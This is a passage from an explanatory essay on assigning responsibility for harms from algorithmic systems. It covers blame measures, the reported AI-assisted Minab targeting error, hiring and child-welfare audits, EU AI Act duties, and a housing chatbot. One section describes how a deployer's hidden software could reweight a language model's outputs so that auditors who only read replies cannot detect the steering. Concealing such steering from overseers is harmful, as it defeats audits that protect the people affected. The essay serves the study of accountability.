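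| Two officers approve, one refuses | Yes, both who approve | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three officers approve | No, none | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Shapley averaging gives the same answer in the top two rows, although they call for different repairs. In the top row, fixing either fault would have prevented the strike. In the second row, the military would have had to fix both. The degree of responsibility differs between the two cases because it is 1 divided by the number of things that would have had to change, counting the factor itself. That makes it useful for planning repairs, but it doesn't divide the harm into shares, since the degrees add up to 2 in the top row and 1.5 in the bottom row.

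The measure also ignores what people knew. An officer who approves a target after reading a warning has the same degree of responsibility as one who approves it with no warning on the screen. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of each situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

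Suppose one in 1,000 recently checked entries is really a civilian building, compared with one in 20 entries that carry an out-of-date warning. If an officer's approval is decisive, his blame for a civilian strike is 0.001 when he approves a recently checked entry and 0.05 when he approves one with a warning. The second figure is 50 times the first, even if both approvals lead to the same civilian harm.

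Those probabilities can be the ones the person actually believed or the ones a competent person would have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about its side effects. If the doctor should have read about them, not knowing is a poor excuse. The choice could matter a great deal at Minab, where commanders who never opened a warning might have believed that the entry was sound. If CNN's sources are right, the platform contained a warning that it was not.

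### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people seldom assign blame by counting possible changes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the human operator closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

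One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane and did not recover. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them in an emergency with confusing instruments. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots and neglected how automation had shaped their skills and their task.

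In a similar case in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was in control. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

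A few well-chosen cases can't show how common the pattern is, but experiments offer some support for it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a person and a car shared control. When both had made an error, participants blamed the car less than the person.

Minab fits Elish's argument only in part. Albergotti's sources blamed analysts, who work far down the chain, and it later emerged that one of them had apparently recorded the change seven years earlier. That looks like a crumple zone. Commanders who chose to bypass a warning are different because they had the information and the authority to wait, so blaming them would not distract from the system's faults. The OECD entry also shows that blame can shift from people to software, which may suit an organisation just as well because software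 can't be punished.

### Can people's choices explain all of an algorithm's bias?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the program that screens people from the training process that produces it. The screening program only turns a person's records into a prediction. People decide which outcome to predict, which inputs to supply and how to run the training, so "the algorithm did it" would be an incomplete explanation. The paper argues that an algorithm's bias can be broken down completely into those three choices. Any gap that remains after correcting them reflects a real difference between the groups in the outcome, which may itself come from unequal schools, neighbourhoods or opportunities.

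Suppose a company's hiring model selects 30% of men and 18% of women, a gap of 12 percentage points. The company retrains the model to predict sales instead of managers' ratings, and the gap falls to 7. It then adds data on work experience that the old application form left out, and the gap falls to 4. Finally, it corrects a training sample that contained too few women, and the gap falls to 3.

| Change | Gap before | Gap after | Part of the gap |
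|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: sales instead of ratings | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Inputs: add missing experience | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Training: representative sample | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Remaining difference in expected sales | 3 | | 3 |

Every point belongs to one of the parts, but the sizes of the parts would probably change if the company made the corrections in another order, as with any decomposition of interacting factors.

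The argument is strongest where an auditor can rerun the model. A computer can reassess 10,000 applications overnight with one detail changed, unaffected by its earlier decisions, which no manager could do. The audit of the care-management algorithm used this approach, changing only the outcome that each model predicted. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues conclude that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove than it is with human decision-makers, if the law requires organisations to keep the data and training records and lets investigators examine them. Sendhil Mullainathan is an author of both this paper and the audit.

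Their decomposition covers only disparities in a model's predictions or selections, so it leaves out a judge who overrides high scores for white defendants more often than for Black ones, as in Virginia, or a benefits office that suspends payments before telephoning recipients. It also divides the disparity "completely" only because the last row of the table is defined as whatever remains after the three corrections. If the company keeps giving women the poorer sales territories, women's expected sales will actually be lower, and the 3 points will seem to come from the applicants rather than from the company's decisions.

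The decomposition also blurs a distinction that auditors rely on, because a deployment choice can cause a model error. For example, an office might leave out an input because it would cost money to collect, and the model might then misjudge people as a result. Both labels are useful to the data team, who need to know where to look in the code and who has to approve the money.

### Objections to studying the model alone

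Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) object to the starting point of this whole approach. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, they argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, and that a technical tool inside one of them can't be fair or unfair by itself. They describe several "traps" for researchers. In the framing trap, researchers test a risk score but leave out the judge who reads it. In the portability trap, they move a tool to another setting and assume its meaning stays the same. In the ripple-effect trap, they overlook how a tool changes the organisation that adopts it, for example by making what it measures seem more important than everything else.

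In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole category of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them from those predictions. They identify seven flaws that recur across very different uses, including proxies that don't match what officials care about, training data that don't match the people scored, limits to how well anyone can predict a life, and accurate predictions that don't lead to good decisions. They argue that because these flaws recur, organisations should have to justify such a system before deploying it, and critics should not have to find its faults one at a time.

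In *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* (2022), Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of that paper, criticizes how researchers use statistics to study discrimination. They usually assume there is no discrimination until the data show otherwise, and they often study one decision at one moment, so they can miss small disadvantages that accumulate. Suppose getting a loan on good terms takes five stages, and 60% of one group and 57% of another pass each stage. With 500 people from each group, a study of a single stage would usually find no statistically significant difference. Over all five stages, 7.8% of the first group and 6.0% of the second succeed, so the second group's success rate is 23% lower.

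Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises a similar objection about Minab, arguing that it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook a school for a base. The AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but it may have amplified existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers made judgements. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

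Not all of these objections count against separating the sources. The framing trap is a reason to include the judge in the audit, as researchers did in Dane County and Virginia. Narayanan's five stages are a reason for the decomposition to cover all five. Wang and colleagues' objection goes further, because even a perfect division of the harm doesn't establish whether the organisation should have been making such predictions at all. An auditor could find that 60% of a child welfare tool's harm comes from the model and 40% from staff without asking whether the county should score families.

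### When one part changes another

The critics' case is strongest when changing the model also changes how staff work. The formula H(c, m, f) lets an auditor replace the model m while keeping human follow-up f the same, but sometimes that combination could not exist.

Suppose a targeting office's reviewers have a total of 100 hours a day, and 1% of the entries in its database are wrong. Planners working by hand prepare 100 targets a day, so each target gets an hour of review. New software prepares 1,000 a day from the same database, equally accurately, so each target gets six minutes. Reviewers catch 90% of mistakes when they have an hour per target, but only 30% when they have six minutes.

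| | By hand | With software | With software, if review stayed as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a day | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong entries among them | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong targets approved | 0.1 | 7 | 1 |

Wrong approvals rise from one every ten days to seven a day. A conventional decomposition would use the last column to attribute 0.9 a day of the increase to the number of targets and 6 to worse review. This would make the staff appear responsible for most of the harm, although they work as many hours as before and the software's pace has cut the time they have for each target to a tenth. Keeping the earlier standard of review, as the last column assumes, would take ten times as many reviewers, and nobody had offered to pay for them.

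Here one factor sets the other. In an interaction, two factors do more harm together than separately, but either could have changed without the other. An auditor can still divide the increase by treating the number of targets as a cause of the quality of review, and then attributing the 6 to the decision to produce 1,000 targets a day. But the auditor must first know why review got worse, and can't tell whether reviewers were overworked or careless if the only data are the number of targets and the share of mistakes caught.

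There is some evidence that this happened in the Iran war, but none that it explains Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. The Decoder mentions a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, while oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded. Investigators would need to know how long anyone spent reviewing the Minab entry, and what they looked at, to establish that the same thing happened there.

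The parts can also change each other over time, as in the feedback loops of policing and credit scoring. Where police patrol affects which crimes they record, and whom a lender refuses affects which repayments it observes. Those records become data for later models, so whether an effect counts as a problem with the data or a result of those choices depends on when the audit is done.

### Different repairs and different owners

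Supporters of the separation can reply that someone still has to make repairs. "The sociotechnical system failed" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify who should fix what. At Minab, different people would have been responsible for fixing the different reported faults.

| Reported fault | Who could have repaired it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note never reached the target database | Defense Intelligence Agency | Link the systems and finish the replacement database |
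| Commanders bypassed out-of-date warnings | Central Command | Block approval until someone checks the entry |
| Target vetting was optional | Pentagon leadership | Require it for targets chosen in advance |
| Software produced targets faster than staff could review them | Commanders, with the vendor | Limit the daily number to what reviewers can handle |
| Civilian-protection office had lost staff | Defense Secretary and Congress | Restore the posts |

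The table does not list a better language model among the repairs. If the reporting is right, retraining Claude would not have corrected a record from before the fence went up. An auditor could reach that useful conclusion only by separating the model from the records and the people around it. AI might even help with some of these repairs. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which could flag a school for a person to examine.

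A weakness of this reply is that dividing a process among owners can leave nobody in charge of the whole, as happened with the British Child Benefit checks. In Minab's case, Cohen's sources say commanders never ordered a standard review in which intelligence analysts would have examined all the relevant evidence. They also say Central Command limited the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. A US official disputed the implied criticism, saying the independent investigation replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Either way, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from most of what the investigators had found.

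The separation works well when an operator can change one part and leave the others alone, as when a hospital switches from predicting cost to predicting illness. It works badly when the parts limit each other, or when the dispute is about whether to have the system at all. A list of repairs is still worth making in those cases, but someone with authority over the whole process has to read it. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Neither a database manager nor an officer with six minutes to approve a target can order those features.

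## How can one test whether a deployment serves its stated purpose?

Whoever has authority over a whole deployment first needs to know whether it achieves the operator's stated purpose. Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluation should compare a system's use with its stated intent and the policy behind it. Such a test has six steps, and several need records that the operator has to start keeping in advance.

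| Step | Records needed | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the purpose as a measurable result | Business case, contract, public statements | The purpose is too vague to fail |
| 2. Compare that result with the predicted outcome | Model documentation, and a sample of people with both quantities measured | The model predicts the wrong thing |
| 3. Compare the people scored with the people the purpose concerns | Counts at every stage, and a census or survey | People who need the service never get a score |
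| 4. Measure model error on a random sample | True outcomes for people above and below the cut-off | Scores are wrong, overall or for one group |
| 5. Record what staff did | What staff saw and when, what they did and why | Staff ignore the output, misuse it or get it too late |
| 6. Estimate the effect against the previous practice | Results for similar people under the old practice | The deployment changes nothing or does harm |

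### The six steps in a job centre

A hypothetical city has a job centre where 4,000 people register each year and a coaching programme with 800 places. Advisers used to choose who got a place, and now a model does. The stated purpose is "to reduce long-term unemployment".

Hardly any result could contradict that wording. The city could rewrite it as a fall of at least 2 percentage points in the share of registered people who are out of work a year later, compared with when advisers choose. It has to set this target before it sees any results, because if it tracks ten unrelated measures and the model affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change.

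The model predicts who will still be claiming unemployment benefit after a year. People stop claiming when they find work, but also when they fall ill, move in with a partner who earns, or give up. Suppose the city calls 300 people one year after they registered and finds 100 out of work, of whom only 60 still claim. A model that predicted benefit claims perfectly would still miss the other 40. Here the city can measure the real outcome if it pays for the calls. When nobody can observe the real outcome, as with undetected crime, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the conclusion holds for several proxies.

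The third step is mostly counting. If 30% of the city's unemployed are over 50 but only 12% of the people the model scores are, the model could be perfectly accurate and still do nothing for most unemployed people over 50.

Measuring model error is harder because coaching may help people find work, which would make a correct warning look like a false one. If the model flags more people than there are places, the city can assign places by lottery and use the outcomes of those who miss out to see what happens to flagged people without coaching. The city also needs a random sample of people the model didn't flag. When the outcome is rare, an auditor can find more cases for the same effort by sampling high scorers more heavily and giving each of them less weight in the results.

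For the fifth step, the city logs each score, what the adviser saw, whether the adviser offered a place, and whether the person turned up. If 400 people get an offer but only 150 attend, a better model won't help much.

For the last step, suppose the city randomly splits a year's registrants into two groups of 2,000. The model fills 400 places in one group and advisers fill 400 in the other. A year later, 600 people in the model's group are out of work (30%) and 620 in the advisers' group (31%). The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point difference is about −2 to 4 points, so the city can't tell whether it met its target or achieved nothing.

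A small effect is likely here because coaching reaches only a fifth of the people who register. Suppose it raises someone's chance of having a job by 5 percentage points when advisers choose who gets it and by 10 when the model does. The advisers' group would then gain 20 extra jobs and the model's group 40. But the city might also have gained 40 by keeping the advisers and doubling the places. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that when resources are very scarce, adding more typically does more good than targeting them better.

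They also recommend comparing complex models with simple predictions. In a large research competition to predict events such as evictions and layoffs, machine learning did about as well as simpler benchmarks that used a few well-chosen facts. The city could therefore add a third group to its trial, in which a one-line rule allocates the places.

The trial shows whether the deployment serves its purpose, and the other steps help explain why. If the list is good, advisers use it and people attend, but nothing changes, the coaching is probably ineffective. A city with little money can start with the first three steps, which need only documents, counts and a small survey. If those reveal a serious mismatch, the city should fix it before paying for a trial.

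### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. Its analysts find candidates through TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into filters and keywords and then runs a search. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews people and decides.

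Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal.

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
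| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

US regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 suggests a selection process is disadvantaging a group. Spanish and EU law set no such threshold.

Totals can hide gaps like these if the groups are matched to different jobs. Suppose analysts shortlist 12% of men for every kind of job, and 12% of women for part-time jobs but only 9% for full-time ones. If 70% of the women's entries are for part-time jobs, women's overall rate is 11.1%, close to the men's 12%. In Barcelona, the vacancies matched to women also paid €1,147 a year less on average. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

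Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people may not have registered, employers or searches may have screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. In the last case, the agency might have served them well.

The salary comparison must also leave out many entries, because men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.9%, is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The near-equal hiring totals are uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

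Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of each disparity came from the mix of candidates, the platform or the analysts. TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record when they do, what keywords they use, which candidates a search leaves out, or the reasons for a shortlist. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records don't give a gender.

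A log of searches would have helped show where women's share of candidates fell. Suppose 200 registered people could do a job, 80 of them women. The search returns 50 profiles, 15 of them women, and the analyst shortlists 10 people, including 3 women. Women's share falls from 40% to 30% at the search and stays at 30% after shortlisting. To find out whether the analyst's keywords or the platform's ranking caused the drop, an auditor would have to rerun the search with other keywords.

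Candidates' preferences could affect who gets full-time jobs even though analysts do the matching, because an analyst will naturally take preferred hours into account if profiles list them. The audit therefore goes too far in ruling out preferences as an explanation for the gap in full-time jobs.

An audit's findings also depend on when it is done. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's chances would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must also have narrowed it. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring for this reason, though as an auditor she has a professional interest in it.

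### Separation from the family as a proxy for harm

Eticas, the organisation behind the Barcelona audit, has also examined a national model that a Latin American government uses to find children who need help. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise the findings without naming the country.

The model uses 280 variables from seven government sources, in a dataset covering 3.9 million children. Each month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children who have the highest scores. Users are told that the score measures a child's vulnerability, but the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. The auditors tested five possible outcomes and found that the developers had chosen this outcome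 because the model could predict it best.

Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme. The agency may not know about them, a judge may leave them at home, or the programme may be full. The model counts all of these children as unharmed, so it directs caseworkers toward children who resemble the agency's past cases.

The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, meaning that the model ranked a child who entered the programme above a child who didn't 94% of the time. But at the cut-off for alerts, it flagged only 73% of the children who entered. About 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme, so in a population of 100,000, the model would flag 219 of the 300 who do and miss 81. It would send 5,000 alerts in total, about 96% of them for children who don't enter the programme.

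Both the 0.94 and the 73% can be correct because a child can rank high without triggering an alert. Suppose the 73% who trigger alerts outrank 98% of other children on average, and the 27% who trigger none outrank 83%. The AUC is the average across both groups, 0.73 × 0.98 + 0.27 × 0.83 = 0.94. Each missed child adds almost as much to the AUC as each child who triggers an alert, even though caseworkers receive no alert about the missed children.

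The 0.94 makes it seem safe for a caseworker to set aside a child without an alert, but the 73% shows that the model misses more than one child in four. Only about 1 in 1,200 children without an alert would enter the programme, so a missing alert is some evidence of low risk. But a caseworker usually looks at a child because somebody is already worried, and that child's risk may be much higher.

Strictly speaking, the AUC doesn't depend on how common separation is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that its rarity inflates the AUC. The AUC therefore can't show that nearly all the alerts are false. Neither the AUC nor the share of false alerts measures how well the model finds children who are being harmed, since both use separation as the outcome.

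The audit also found a mismatch at the third step. The model scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information, although the developers had left both groups out of training and testing. Migrant children are probably under-represented because many lack a national identity number. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, which could reflect missing records for foreign children rather than lower risk.

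Scores also rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard take as confirmation that the model works as a poverty detector. This is weaker evidence, because higher scores for poor children would be correct predictions if the agency separates poor families more often, whether or not it should. Eticas had publicly raised the concern about poverty detection before the audit, and outsiders can't check the findings while the report is secret.

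### What audit laws test

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but not of the wider hiring process. An employer whose tool selects men and women equally often can pass even if its recruiters then interview mostly men. Galdón-Clavell argues that Barcelona's near-equal totals would have passed such an audit. This is plausible, but a New York auditor would look at the tool's selections, not at who got hired.

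Galdón-Clavell also cites a 2024 study that found only about 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and that 96% of those audits reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish, so the 96% figure is a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

When the EU's AI Act refers to a system's purpose, it usually means the purpose set by the provider, not by the deployer, which is the organisation using the system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Performance" is the system's ability to achieve that purpose.

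Suppose a vendor sells a job centre a recruitment system intended to find profiles that match a search. The system could do this very well, meeting the vendor's purpose, while the job centre fails to meet its own because it helps no one over 55. A public body that builds its own system is also the provider, so the two purposes should coincide.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover parts of the six steps. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test such a system against measures and thresholds they set in advance for its intended purpose. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a purpose such as reducing unemployment a year later. If deployers control the input data, the wording quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* requires it to be "sufficiently representative"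 for the intended purpose.

Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what this assessment must contain, including the process, the people affected, the likely harms, human oversight and complaint arrangements. The list does not require an estimate of whether the deployment will achieve the public body's purpose.

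Most of these duties don't apply yet. The definitions took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission. But the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By then only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

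Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit can certify an unjust policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Their objection also applies to the six steps, because a deployment could pass all of them while serving a purpose it should never have had. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors shouldn't make policy. But auditors can record who chose the purpose and what alternatives they considered, which gives legislators and the public something specific to challenge.

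### Who shaped a chatbot's answer?

Three parties shape every reply from a language model. The developer trains the model, the deployer gives it standing instructions and perhaps documents to search, and the user asks for something.

Suppose a city puts a housing assistant on its website so that tenants facing eviction can get legal help in time. Tenants have 14 days to respond to court papers. The city instructs the model to answer each question accurately in no more than 60 words. A tenant asks whether her landlord can evict her for late rent. The model gives a short, correct answer that doesn't mention the deadline, and she misses it.

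The city can investigate by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it runs the same 100 questions through four versions of the assistant.

| Model | Word limit | Replies that leave out the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| City's model | 60 words | 70 |
| City's model | None | 20 |
| Another model | 60 words | 72 |
| Another model | None | 18 |

Changing the model makes almost no difference, while removing the limit prevents 50 of the 70 omissions. The user's wording may matter too. If the test questions mention court papers, perhaps only 10 replies leave out the deadline even with the limit. But the city can't expect tenants to ask about a deadline they have never heard of, so it could have the assistant ask whether any papers have arrived.

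An outside auditor who can only read the replies can't run this test. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that the replies alone may not be enough to identify the cause. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, P. The deployer's software can change these probabilities before the system picks a word:

new probability = P × e^(λs) / (sum of P × e^(λs) over all possible words)

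Suppose software adjusts a model's word probabilities P by giving each word a score s and applying the scores with strength λ. If an auditor observes probabilities Q, the software could have produced exactly Q by setting s to log(Q/P)/λ, provided that the model gave some probability to every word that Q allows. A different model could also produce Q without any adjustment.

For simplicity, this example treats a whole reply as one choice. One model mentions the deadline 30% of the time because of its training. Another would mention it 80% of the time, but the deployer's software multiplies the probability of mentioning it by 0.375 and the probability of leaving it out by 3.5, which gives 30% and 70%. An auditor who only reads replies cannot tell the two systems apart, no matter how many they read. Hidden instructions, retrieved documents and further training can have similarly overlapping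 effects.

Camargo's argument is theoretical and offers no evidence that major companies secretly steer replies like this. It also does not apply when an auditor has access to the model or the deployer's settings. Camargo suggests keeping signed records of the model version, instructions, document sources and software settings in use at each moment. The records matter because a deployer can change the settings without changing the model's name. They would show which settings produced a reply, but someone would still have to judge whether those settings were acceptable.

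Responsibility can be unclear even when everybody cooperates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an assessment of a system that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, and the developers had worked hard to base the system's answers on reliable sources. The assessors still had to ask who was responsible for accuracy, updates and preventing harm once the advice reached a farmer.

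### Following instructions and failing the purpose

In *What Comes After Auditing*, Rastogi argues that auditors of generative models should separate algorithmic errors from problems with how people specified the task. Many of these tasks are subjective, so people may disagree about what a good answer is, and retraining the model on more examples doesn't settle that.

In the housing example, an auditor can compare each reply with both the instructions and the purpose.

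| Reply to the tenant | Follows the instructions? | Serves the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct words, no deadline | Yes | No |
| 50 words, deadline given as 30 days | No, it is inaccurate | No |
| 90 correct words, with the 14-day deadline | No, it is too long | Yes |
| 50 correct words, with the 14-day deadline | Yes | Yes |

The 30-day reply is a model mistake if the model had the correct information. If the model copied the number from an out-of-date page on the city's website, the city has to correct the page. The reply without a deadline comes from a flawed task specification, because the city never asked for what its purpose required. A careful human assistant who knew only the instructions might have written the same reply.

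This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A deployment can fail even when the model follows its developer's rules, the city's instructions and the tenant's request. The first reply would get a perfect score on a test of whether the model follows instructions. Training the model to follow them more strictly could make the deployment worse, because it would stop writing the 90-word replies that include the deadline.

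Developers could instead train models to act on the purpose behind an instruction. That would help the tenant if the model inferred the purpose correctly and the word limit was arbitrary. But if the city also sends the replies as text messages and its system cuts them off after 60 words, a 90-word reply with the deadline in its last sentence would reach her without the deadline. The model can't account for the cutoff unless somebody tells it. The city could write both the purpose and the reason for the limit into the instructions, then count how many tenants get legal help within 14 days.
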